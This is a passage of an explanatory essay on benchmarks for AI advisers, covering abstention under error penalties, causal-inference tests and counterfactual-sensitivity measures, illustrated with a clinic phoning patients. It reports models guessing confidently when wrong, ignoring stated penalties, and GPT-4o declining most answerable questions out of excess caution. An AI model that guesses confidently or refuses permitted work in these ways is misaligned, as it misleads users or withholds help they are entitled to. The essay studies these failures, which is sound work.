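The second step is the threshold rule with $L = 0$. On SimpleQA, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three-quarters of them wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. The paper's preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), adds two prominent cases. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 programming problems, gives a broken repair the same score as an admission of uncertainty. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500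 difficult academic questions, gives no credit for "I don't know" in its main score. It also reports calibration error, but this cannot replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero.

The fourth step has the least direct support. Developers seem very likely to respond to leaderboards, but Kalai and colleagues did not test whether models guessed less after their developers changed the grading.

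They propose penalising errors in existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A model can then decide whether to guess or abstain based on the penalty, as students do in exams. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that weighs errors differently from the test's designers would lose points even if its judgement were sound.

One experiment tested whether a developer would want to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. It used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

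| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With the safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard if judging by accuracy alone, but adopt it if judging by the penalised score. Most of this reversal comes from the penalty itself, since the safeguard also helped when the team applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models. When the models ran without the safeguard, stating the rule raised their scores by 0.03 to 0.20, because they adjusted how often they answered. The safeguard also slightly improved accuracy when the prompt told models never to abstain, but for that condition the team had changed the safeguard to choose the better of two answers,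 so the result is weak evidence about open rubrics.

A model's default behaviour can also hide some of what it knows. With no rule stated, Claude declined roughly a third of the questions. When it was told to guess, its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had declined some questions out of caution rather than ignorance.

All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Without the safeguard, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by declining every question.

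Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics make a test less realistic, because people rarely tell an AI how serious an error would be. A model could follow every stated threshold and still treat a wrong elevator capacity as no more serious than a wrong acronym.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Wang and colleagues found an even weaker response with their RiskEval test, which varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, yet the models still answered nearly every question, including on Humanity's Last Exam, where they were mostly wrong. Their stated confidence did not change with the penalty either. Telling the models to use that confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

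As with DeepSeek-V3.2 earlier, applying the threshold rule mechanically to stated confidence helped every model, but it helped most where confidence was modest. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, and the rule raised its adjusted score from −0.69 to −0.004. Qwen3-Next in its reasoning mode was 94% confident on average, and its score rose only from −0.79 to −0.37. Even with the rule applied, none of the ten models reached zero, the score of a system that always abstains.

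Perhaps the models did not realise that abstaining was an acceptable reply. Moon (2026) tests this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using twelve versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts gave the threshold directly, so the models did not have to work it out from a penalty. Half of the prompts also included a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". On 500 trivia questions, the average share that the models declined was:

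| Prompt | No threshold | 50% threshold | 75% threshold | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At the 75% threshold, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models were mainly responding to the phrase, so the 91% rate alone could wrongly suggest that they were carefully following a strict rule.

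A model that already declines 93% of questions has little room to decline more, but abstention also failed to rise without the extra line, where there was plenty of room. In four other models that declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, it rose by at most 3.4 points. The models may also have thought themselves less than 50% likely to be right on nearly every question. That would explain the flat abstention with the line, but it would mean they badly underrated some of their answers. Moon took the probability the model gave to each answer being true, corrected it against graded answers, and used the result to decide when to answer. At the 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right.

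Without the extra line, the decisions were also sometimes inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a 50% threshold should also decline it at 90% if its confidence in its answer hasn't changed. Across the twelve versions, decisions broke this pattern on between 1% and 40% of questions.

To test whether the models were failing to estimate confidence or to apply the rule, Moon showed them their own answers, each with a stated probability of being correct. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, they averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt described the same choice without a question or answer. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did noticeably better with a stated probability, but raising the threshold still barely changed how often they declined to give answers of their own.

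Training one of the models to follow thresholds did not solve the problem. After Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 17% of questions at a 30% threshold and 31% at 50%, although it should answer fewer when the threshold is stricter. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at a 75% threshold from 1% to over 90%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same added sentence still made it answer almost every question.

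Applying the threshold outside the model is more dependable, but only if the correction for overconfidence suits the questions. When Moon fitted the correction on one trivia collection and used it on another with more obscure subjects, the system scored worse at the 75% threshold than if it had abstained every time.

These failures occurred in small models, but the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. RiskEval included several commercial models, though mostly smaller, cheaper ones. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so current systems may follow stated rules better.

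### Whether confidence drives abstention at all

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) present evidence that abstention is more than a habit triggered by certain phrases, which might be all it is if the stated penalty hardly matters. They first gave 1,000 four-option questions to GPT-4o with no way to abstain, and measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

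GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted which questions it would decline. A 10-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at about 77% confidence the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant material. Three other models showed a similar pattern. Their stated confidence also helped predict abstention, even though it was worse at predicting which answers were right.

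To test whether confidence causes abstention, the team altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between its average activity on 25 questions where it was confident and its average on 25 where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model worked on 500 new questions. Without this change, the model abstained on 28.2% of the new questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

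This experiment is suggestive, but the team sorted questions into confident and unconfident by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of the abstain option. The pattern they added may therefore have partly encoded an inclination to abstain, which would make the result less surprising. The first experiment avoids this problem because it measured confidence before the model had the option to abstain, but it only shows a correlation.

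Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the threshold was about 46%, it abstained about half the time, though it should nearly always have answered. Moon, citing the same experiments, notes that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was 10%.

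Wording mattered here too. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o produced hardly any abstention in Gemma until the threshold reached 80%, so the team generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that made Gemma abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%. This helps reconcile the studies, because confidence seems to influence which questions a model declines, while the wording of the prompt has a large effect on how many. The stated penalty for an error should determine how many questions a model declines, but it has a weaker effect than wording, and in some models almost none. A benchmark therefore has to vary the penalty and the wording separately, and check which questions the model declines as well as how many.

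### Questions that cannot be answered as posed

A confidence threshold doesn't help much when a question has no correct answer. A model may have high confidence in a reply only because it filled in a missing detail without detecting the gap, and it will then answer because its confidence is above the threshold.

AbstentionBench also includes questions with unknown answers, missing details or no objective answer. When Kirichenko and colleagues introduced it in 2025, they tested 20 models and found that larger ones were little better at abstaining. Fine-tuning models to reason at length made them 24% worse at this on average. A plausible explanation is that the problems used in this training all have answers, so models are never rewarded for pointing out that a problem has none.

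A model can also notice that a question lacks context and still answer it. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, with no context. ChatGPT noted that the meaning depends on context, then proposed "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. ChatGPT would pass a test of recognising ambiguity but fail a test of holding back or asking for the context. A benchmark needs to score these skills separately because a model that misses the ambiguity has to learn to spot it, while one that already spots it has to learn not to guess.

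Such tests often use pairs of questions that are identical except that one omits a necessary fact. In the clinic example, the answerable question might give all the earlier figures for Anna, and the unanswerable one would leave out the cost of the call. If an AI earns credit for a pair only by answering the complete question correctly and declining the incomplete one, it scores zero if it always answers or always abstains. An AI that abstained at random would pass at most a quarter of the pairs on average.

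Writing the incomplete version takes care, because missing information does not always prevent a decision. By the earlier figures, calling Anna saves the clinic 12 francs on average before the cost of the call. If the question specifies only that a call costs less than 10 francs, the AI should still advise calling. If the question gives no price, the AI could reply that the clinic should call Anna if a call costs less than 12 francs. A grader that accepts only "I don't know" would mark that reply as a failure to abstain, although it is probably the most helpful one.

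Moon's results show that measured abstention rates can depend heavily on that sort of grading. Without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in their first sentence. Another 7.7% did not, but a language model grader judged that they gave no answer. For one reasoning model, the two ways of counting gave abstention rates of 1% and 20%. Phrasing can also affect abstention on unanswerable questions. Moon cites work by Kim and Jung on multiple-choice questions with no valid option, in which an instruction to abstain affected models more than the size of the penalty did.

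A robot faces the same problem when its instructions are ambiguous, but it can act on only one interpretation, whereas a chatbot can answer under one and mention another. Suppose a hospital robot must take "the wheelchair" to the MRI scanner and finds two, only one of which is safe near the magnet. Fetching the safe one scores 1 point, fetching the other scores −3, and refusing scores 0. Picking at random has an expected score of −1. If asking a nurse deducts 0.1 points and the nurse knows which chair to use, asking first scores 0.9.

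The possibility of asking changes the threshold. If a question costs $k$ points and always resolves the ambiguity, the robot should act without asking only when

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{k}{1+L}$$

Here the threshold for acting is 97.5% when the robot can ask a nurse, compared with 75% when it can only refuse. A test that offers only "act" or "refuse" would therefore accept decisions that are much too risky for a robot that can ask. The benchmark has to let the robot ask a question, answer it, and then score what the robot does next. It should also include clear instructions, because a robot that asks unnecessary questions wastes the nurse's time.

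### Declining too often

Tests in which every question calls for abstention cannot detect excessive abstention. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes one such test, with 100 questions adapted from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The models receive no supporting documents, and any answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one. The score is the percentage of replies that begin with "ABSTAIN", so a useless program that always printed that word would get 100%. The paper states that this test measures whether an instruction to abstain works, and it also reports a 50-item test that gives credit for correct answers.

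Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o shows what excessive caution can cost. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In fact every question had one. When GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% right. With the option to abstain it declined 56.6% of the questions, got 30.0% right and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose, but only to 69.1%. From these figures one can calculate its average score under different penalties:

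| Penalty for an error | Answer everything | GPT-4o with the option to abstain | Decline everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.09 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −0.10 | 0 |

GPT-4o's choices about when to answer score higher than both always answering and never answering only when the penalty for an error is between about 1.5 and 2.2 times the reward for a correct answer. Below that range, always answering scores best, and above it, never answering does. Considered alone, the drop in its error rate from 36.3% to 13.4% would look like a clear improvement at any penalty.

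A score that rewards correct answers and penalises errors already counts unnecessary abstention against a system, as long as the test contains enough questions that the system could answer. But the score becomes less informative about unnecessary abstention as the penalty for errors grows. Moon calculated how much his models would have gained over always abstaining if they had answered only the questions they would get right. On the scale where abstaining scores $t$, the gain was 0.24 points a question at a 50% threshold but only 0.05 at 90%. Because always abstaining scores close to the best available result at the higher threshold, a benchmark for high-stakes use should also report how many answerable questions the system declined.

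## Causal reasoning: predicting what an intervention will do

An AI may be well calibrated about which patients will miss their scans, and may decline to advise when it knows too little, yet still be wrong about how a phone call would affect attendance. Staff at the clinic do not choose at random which patients to call, so an AI that uses the clinic's records to predict the effect of a new call has to correct for how staff chose.

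### A model of the clinic

Suppose half the clinic's patients are at high risk of missing a scan. Staff phone most of these patients and few of the others, and a call lowers the risk in both groups.

| Patients | Share phoned | Miss without a call | Miss with a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk half | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Other half | 20% | 10% | 5% |

Out of 1,000 patients, staff phone 400 who are at high risk of missing their scans and 100 others. Of these 500, 165 (33%) miss their scans, compared with 90 (18%) of the 500 whom nobody phones. An AI that compared these two percentages would conclude that calls nearly double missed scans. But if staff phoned everyone, 22.5% would miss (the average of 40% for high-risk patients and 5% for the others), and if they phoned no one, 30% would. Calls look harmful because most of them go to people who often miss scans anyway.

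Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. At the earlier prices of 200 francs for an idle slot and 5 for a call, phoning everyone costs the clinic an average of 50 francs a patient and phoning no one costs 60. An AI that advised staff to stop calling would therefore have a regret of 10 francs a patient.

A structural causal model describes the process that produced the records. It has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and from a disturbance $U$ that covers everything the model leaves out. With $R$ for risk, $C$ for a call and $M$ for a missed scan, the clinic's model is

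$$R = U_R, \qquad C = f_C(R, U_C), \qquad M = f_M(R, C, U_M)$$

Researchers usually draw this as a graph with arrows from $R$ to $C$, from $R$ to $M$ and from $C$ to $M$. Risk is a confounder because it affects both who gets a call and who misses. An intervention replaces the equation for $C$ with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged, so risk no longer affects who gets a call.

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory, distinguishes three levels of causal question. The lowest is association, which concerns what goes together in the records, such as how often phoned patients miss:

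$$P(M \mid C{=}1) = \sum_r P(M \mid C{=}1, r)\,P(r \mid C{=}1) = 0.40 \times 0.8 + 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.33$$

The next is intervention, which concerns what would happen if staff phoned everyone:

$$P(M \mid do(C{=}1)) = \sum_r P(M \mid C{=}1, r)\,P(r) = 0.40 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.225$$

The two formulas use the same rates but different weights, because 80% of phoned patients are high-risk and only 50% of all patients are.

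The second formula works only if the records include each patient's risk. Suppose staff at one clinic decide whom to phone on a hunch and record only who got a call and who missed. Another clinic might toss a coin to decide whether to phone each patient, and its calls might annoy people enough to raise the missed rate from 18% to 33%. The two clinics would have identical records, so no analysis of those records could show whether calls help. The effect is then called not identifiable, and a good adviser should abstain.

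Pearl's highest level covers counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. For example, suppose nobody phoned Clara, a high-risk patient, and she missed her scan. A counterfactual question is whether she would have come if someone had phoned.

To answer, give each high-risk patient a hidden number $U_M$, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Suppose a patient misses if her number is below 50 without a call, or below 40 with one. The calculation has three steps:

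1. Infer the hidden facts from what happened. Clara missed without a call, so her number is below 50.
2. Change the equation for the call, so that she now gets one.
3. Predict the outcome with the same hidden number. She would still miss if it is below 40, which has a probability of 40/50, so there is a 20% chance that she would have come.

This answer depends on an assumption that the rates of missed appointments cannot establish. Suppose instead that a high-risk patient who gets a call misses her appointment if her number is above 60. The rates are still 50% and 40%, but now Clara would certainly have come if called. Even a very large trial of phone calls could not distinguish these two models, because the same appointment can never be observed both with and without a call. A benchmark with questions about individual cases therefore has to state its equations. The second level is usually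 enough for deciding whom to phone tomorrow.

### Symbolic questions with computed answers

Once researchers have written down a structural causal model, a program can compute the right answer to any question about it. The CLadder benchmark (2023) uses answers computed this way to test language models. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), it has about 10,000 questions, which were generated from a collection of causal graphs at all three of Pearl's levels and translated into ordinary language.

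Scores have since risen close to the maximum. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on newly generated CLadder questions. GPT-4 answered 71% correctly, and GPT-5.5 with moderate reasoning answered 95%. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing gets about half of them right.

But a question can mention an intervention without requiring causal reasoning. If the clinic's staff had chosen which patients to phone by tossing a coin, simply comparing phoned and unphoned patients would have given the right effect. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* that 58% of the intervention and counterfactual questions their generator first produced could be answered correctly with a calculation from a lower level. They then rejected many such questions, and GPT-5.4-mini got 46% right on the resulting test.

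CLadder is even easier to exploit. Many of its questions about average effects state two rates and ask whether an intervention would raise the chance of something. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question uses "increase" or "decrease" gives the right answer almost every time. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, which scored 87% using surface features such as the question's length, a few of its numbers and whether certain phrases appear.

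### Whether models recall or reason

A long-standing objection to causal benchmarks is that models recall causal facts instead of reasoning. A model trained on many statements that smoking causes cancer can answer a question about smoking without doing any causal inference. The survey *Causality for Large Language Models* (2024) reports evidence that models depend mainly on the context and domain knowledge they are given, though they can still do some causal reasoning from numbers alone.

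The usual way to rule out recall is to invent a world the model cannot have read about. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on the version of CLadder with nonsense words and 95% on the version whose causal relations contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary stories. Recalled facts about the world cannot explain those scores.

Clarke and colleagues therefore make a different criticism, that models have learned patterns in how CLadder's questions are generated. Copies of the questions have circulated online since 2023. Four open models that probably had not seen them scored between 52% and 64%, but all four exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 examples. When the team deleted the description of the causal graph from the questions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted numbers needed for the calculation, accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above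 chance.

The deletion results are weaker evidence of shortcuts than they look. A question that lists the missed rates separately for high-risk and other patients practically reveals what to adjust for, even without the graph. When an everyday story lacks numbers, guessing from background knowledge is a sensible way to choose between yes and no. The shortcut explanation also fits some results badly. On one type of counterfactual question, the random forest scored 49%, about chance, while GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 93%. Reasoning raised Sol's accuracy across all questions from 84% to 93.5%, and it is not obvious why reasoning would help a model that had only memorised patterns. Contamination probably inflates CLadder scores but seems unlikely to explain them fully.

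Clarke and colleagues' other main evidence comes from CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with invented names. A typical question describes a chain of events, such as X causing V1 and V1 causing V2, and the model must say whether the last event would have occurred if the first had not. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored only 52% when told to answer in one word. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that success on CLadder does not carry over to similar problems.

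That result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's original tests. In *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) also found that GPT-4o was near chance with a plain prompt, at 53%, but it reached 89% when the prompt led it through the three steps used for Clara and then had it check its work. It would be odd if a much newer model could not do the same. One possible explanation is that the questions rely on unstated conventions. "X and V1 together cause V2" does not specify whether X alone would be enough, and Dai and colleagues classify CounterBench's questions as ambiguous. The guided prompt included worked examples, from which a model could learn the conventions. Two doctoral students who averaged 98% on a sample of the questions had also practised on examples beforehand.

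Invented names do not remove shortcuts either, since the random forest scored 79% on CounterBench using only surface features. To rule out both kinds of recall, a test needs unfamiliar content and a generator whose patterns the model has not had a chance to learn.

Recall can be useful in an AI adviser. If a clinic has no data of its own, an AI that can recall that reminder calls usually help is better than one with no relevant information. The danger is that the AI will rely on its training even when the clinic's data contradict it.

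### Statistical traps

In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested for this danger with a fictional drink. They generated data in which the drink was either good or bad for health, and named it either HealthPlus or UltraSugar. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial whenever it was named HealthPlus and harmful whenever it was named UltraSugar, regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ignored the name but called the drink beneficial every time, so it too was right in only two of the four cases. Claude would have passed a test that only swapped the names.

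This example illustrates CausalPitfalls, a benchmark with 75 questions and 75 generated datasets containing traps such as Simpson's paradox. Each problem comes in five versions. The easiest includes an instruction to adjust for a named confounder, while the hardest includes only the question of whether the treatment affects the outcome. Comparing an AI's performance on these two versions can show whether it notices a trap without a warning. The symbolic questions can't show this because their wording usually reveals what kind of calculation to do.

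Letting models write and run code improved their results in every category, so some of the failures were probably arithmetic errors. The scores also depend on GPT-4o's grading, although three statisticians checked 150 of its grades. The examples use models that were already old by late 2026, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

An AI can also make a mistake by adjusting for too much. Suppose the clinic's calls work by getting patients to confirm their appointments. If the AI compares only phoned and unphoned patients who confirmed, it will find little difference, because it has removed the calls' effect on confirmation. It should adjust for a patient's risk before the call but not for what the call changed.

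### Real studies

Nobody has a list of equations that describes a real clinic, so researchers who study policies with past data have to find a situation that works somewhat like an experiment. If the clinic phones only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they can compare patients just above and just below that line, a design called regression discontinuity. If one branch starts phoning and another does not, they can compare the changes in the two branches' rates of missed appointments, a design called difference-in-differences. Choosing a design that could reveal the effect and stating its assumptions is called identification, and calculating the size of the effect is called estimation.

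*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) scores these two steps separately on 174 questions from political science papers and textbooks. The AI receives the question, the data and a description of the variables. GPT-5.3 named the right general strategy for 81% of the questions but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. The most common mistake was leaving out variables it needed to adjust for.

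The 38% probably understates the model's ability. In 28 of the 108 failures, the model correctly chose regression discontinuity but gave the effect at the cutoff a different technical label from the one in the answer key. The figure would be 54% if the key had accepted that label and those 28 answers contained no other mistakes. Another 24 failures came from textbook exercises based on a single study of home visits to infants, which the model treated as a randomised trial when the key required adjustment for 25 background variables. Sawarni and colleagues suspect that the word "assignment" in the question misled it. The model may also have remembered that the original programme was a randomised trial, from which a statistician later removed some treated families to create a harder exercise.

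These exercises also show why the two scores need to be separate, since a benchmark that checked only the final number could pass an AI whose method works by luck. On the 40 questions that called for this kind of adjustment, the model chose the right strategy only 40% of the time, yet its typical error in the size of the effect was 4%. Ignoring the background variables happened to make little difference to the estimates in those data. In the clinic example, the same mistake would turn a benefit of 7.5 percentage points into an apparent harm of 15.

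*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) moves further from textbook problems by supplying no causal graph. It is built from 744 published studies of policies such as tax reforms and medical insurance. The AI receives a study's background and aim and has to propose a design, including its variables, assumptions and checks. GPT-5.1 did best, with an overall score of 0.578, and chose the same statistical model as the original study 49% of the time. Splitting the work among several AI agents with different roles improved scores by up to 25%.

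Agreement with a published study is an imperfect standard. Two competent economists might design a study of the same tax reform differently, and the published design could be the weaker one. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their single answer key. A model might also reproduce a famous paper's answer from its training data. These benchmarks can test whether an AI follows accepted research practice in messy situations, but they cannot check its predictions against a known true effect, as benchmarks that use generated worlds can.

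### Data analysis in generated worlds

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) combines the known answers of the symbolic tests with the data analysis of real research. For each scene, it generates a new structural causal model, has a language model write a story around it, and produces a table of data, often with some variables measured badly. The AI can run code on the data. Some questions ask for an effect and a margin of error, and when the effect is not identifiable, the correct answer is to abstain.

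The test covered twelve systems, including several released in the second half of 2026. The table below shows how six of them scored on the harder of its two exams, averaged over three runs. The first two columns cover tasks with a right or wrong answer, including abstention.

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks passed in all three runs | Typical error in estimates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
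| GPT-6 Astra | 90% | 87% | 0.155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85% | 81% | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 84% | 81% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 68% | 0.121 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 64% | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 58% | 0.232 |

Astra was best at deciding which questions the data could answer, but GLM 5.3 gave slightly more accurate estimates and had the highest combined score on the exam. On the easier exam, which imitates the mix of problems in real datasets, Astra passed 96% of the tasks graded right or wrong, although there were only 34 of them.

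All twelve systems could work out the causal graph from the story. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because the scene contained an instrument. An instrument is something that affects the outcome only by influencing who gets the treatment. In the clinic it might be a clerk's day off, which reduces the number of calls. Comparing those days with others can show how calls affect the patients the absent clerk would have phoned. Estimating the effect on all patients requires further assumptions, because the others may respond differently. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

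The systems were also overconfident. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in three-quarters of the misses the interval was centred on the right value but too narrow. If an AI estimates that a call cuts a patient's risk by 4 points, give or take 1, the clinic can go ahead, because even a 3-point cut is more than the 2.5 points needed to justify the call's cost. If the margin should be 6 points instead, the clinic may want to run a trial first.

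These results are the strongest evidence so far against the claim that models only recall their training data. The worlds are new, and scores stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed the stories and variable names but kept everything else the same. The generator is now public, though, so future models could learn its patterns, as models may have learned CLadder's. The stories also state which variables affect which, but a clinic's records would not. A high score therefore shows that an AI can reason from a causal graph it is given, but not whether it could work out the right graph for a real clinic.

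### Choosing experiments

When existing data cannot settle a question, an adviser can propose an experiment rather than just abstain. The clinic where staff phone on a hunch and the clinic where calls annoy people have the same records, but choosing by coin toss which of the next 400 patients to call would almost certainly tell them apart, since calls lower the missed rate by 7.5 points in the first and raise it by 15 in the second. The trial's margin of error would be about nine points, however, so it could easily fail to prove that calls help in the first clinic. Measuring the effect of the AI's own advice requires a similar experiment, in which staff receive the advice only in randomly chosen cases.

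Leban and colleagues describe two interactive benchmarks that test whether an AI can choose such experiments. CausaLab lets the AI make a limited number of interventions in a fictional laboratory, and scores how well it recovers the underlying mechanism and predicts new cases. CausalGame uses 14 game stories with noisy measurements, and scores whether the evidence supports the causal claims in the AI's report. Such tests can identify an AI that analyses data well but doesn't collect the data it needs, though a poor score may also reflect trouble with using the tools or planning over many steps.

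ACED tests the same skill in simulated greenhouses and hospital wards. Gemini 3.1 Pro could repair hardly any of them, yet it passed 65% of the right-or-wrong tasks on the hard CausalDS exam, which supplies data that has already been collected. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but an organisation that wants an AI to decide what to try next should not rely on a test that supplies all the data.

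## Counterfactual sensitivity: changing the decision when the relevant facts change

An adviser that analyses data well may still overlook a line in a patient's record that should change its advice. Counterfactual sensitivity means changing a decision when a relevant fact changes, and keeping it when only irrelevant details change. To test it, researchers edit a case, show the AI the original and edited versions separately, and compare the two decisions. The AI only has to decide each case as it stands. It does not have to answer a counterfactual question at Pearl's highest level, such as whether Clara would have come if someone had phoned her.

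### Three edits to Anna's record

At the earlier prices, phoning Anna costs 5 francs and saves 12 on average. Suppose a tester makes three separate edits to her record:

| Edit | Misses without a call | Misses with a call | Saving, before the cost of the call | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 24% | 12 francs | Phone |
| She confirmed this morning | 4% | 3% | 2 francs | Do not phone |
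| Her street name has a typo | 30% | 24% | 12 francs | Phone |
| Her phone number is three years old | 30% | 26% | 8 francs | Phone |

The last row assumes that a third of numbers that old no longer work. The AI should be less confident that a call will bring Anna in, but the call is still worth making. An AI that overlooked the number's age would give the right advice anyway, so a test that recorded only the advice would miss the mistake. The tester must also ask for the probability and check that it moves from 24% to about 26%. If 60% of such numbers no longer worked, a call would save only 4.80 francs, and the same oversight would lead to the wrong choice.

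### Two error rates

Let $x$ be the original case and $x'$ the edited one, $d$ the AI's decision and $d^*$ the right one. The two error rates are

$$\text{missed changes} = P\bigl(d(x') = d(x) \mid d^*(x') \neq d^*(x)\bigr)$$
$$\text{false changes} = P\bigl(d(x') \neq d(x) \mid d^*(x') = d^*(x)\bigr)$$

Whether an edit is relevant depends on the decision, not on how much text it changes. Anna's old phone number is relevant to the forecast but not to the choice.

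A trivial policy can bring either rate to zero. An AI that advises phoning everyone never makes a false change, but it misses every relevant one. A policy that always changes its advice is harder to build, because the AI sees only one version of the record at a time. But a program that advised phoning only when the record had an even number of letters would change its advice after every edit that added one letter. For those edits, it would miss no relevant change but make a false change every time the edit was irrelevant.

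Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove that neither rate limits the other, and argue that no single number can replace them. Averaging fails because an AI that always changes its decision and one that never does both get an average error rate of 50%. Multiplying the share of relevant edits an AI responds to by the share of irrelevant edits it ignores avoids this problem, since both AIs then score zero. But the product doesn't show which mistake an AI makes, so a benchmark should report the two rates as well.

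Another solution is to score the versions of a case together, as in the paired tests of abstention, and give a point only if every decision is right. This also catches an AI that changes its decision but picks another wrong option.

Chen and colleagues measured both rates for seven AI judges, models that grade text, which were asked whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict. The team converted each judge's numerical score into a verdict using a cutoff chosen so that the judge ignored at least 90% of irrelevant edits. At these cutoffs, the judges ignored 94.5% of irrelevant edits but responded to only 31.9% of relevant ones. A different cutoff could have reduced one type of error while increasing the other, so two systems are comparable only at similar false-change rates.

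These methods are older than today's models. CheckList (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2020) included tests of whether a language system's output stays the same, or moves in a stated direction, when its input is changed. The same year, Gardner and colleagues introduced contrast sets, in which experts make small edits to a test item that usually change its correct answer, and measured how often a model got every item in a set right. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned school mathematics problems into templates to vary the names and numbers or add an irrelevant sentence.

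### Making and checking an edit

A minimal edit changes the fact under test and as little else as possible. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) prompts a language model to rewrite only the clause that states the fact and to add no new information about the people involved.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made 5,383 pairs of medical cases. They chose cases with two almost equally probable diagnoses, then had a language model replace the findings that favoured the correct diagnosis with findings typical of its rival. At least two of three AI judges had to agree that the edited case pointed to the rival. Four physicians then checked 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1% of them.

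Deciding which facts are relevant is the hard part. When a decision follows complete written rules, a program can work out the correct answer before and after each edit. Otherwise, the tester needs a causal model, like the one that gives Anna's risks, or agreement among experts. A patient's gender is irrelevant to many triage decisions but not all, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed cases containing gender-specific medical terms before swapping genders. It also repeated its analysis using only cases where most physicians recommended the same thing for both versions. Each physician saw at most one version of any case.

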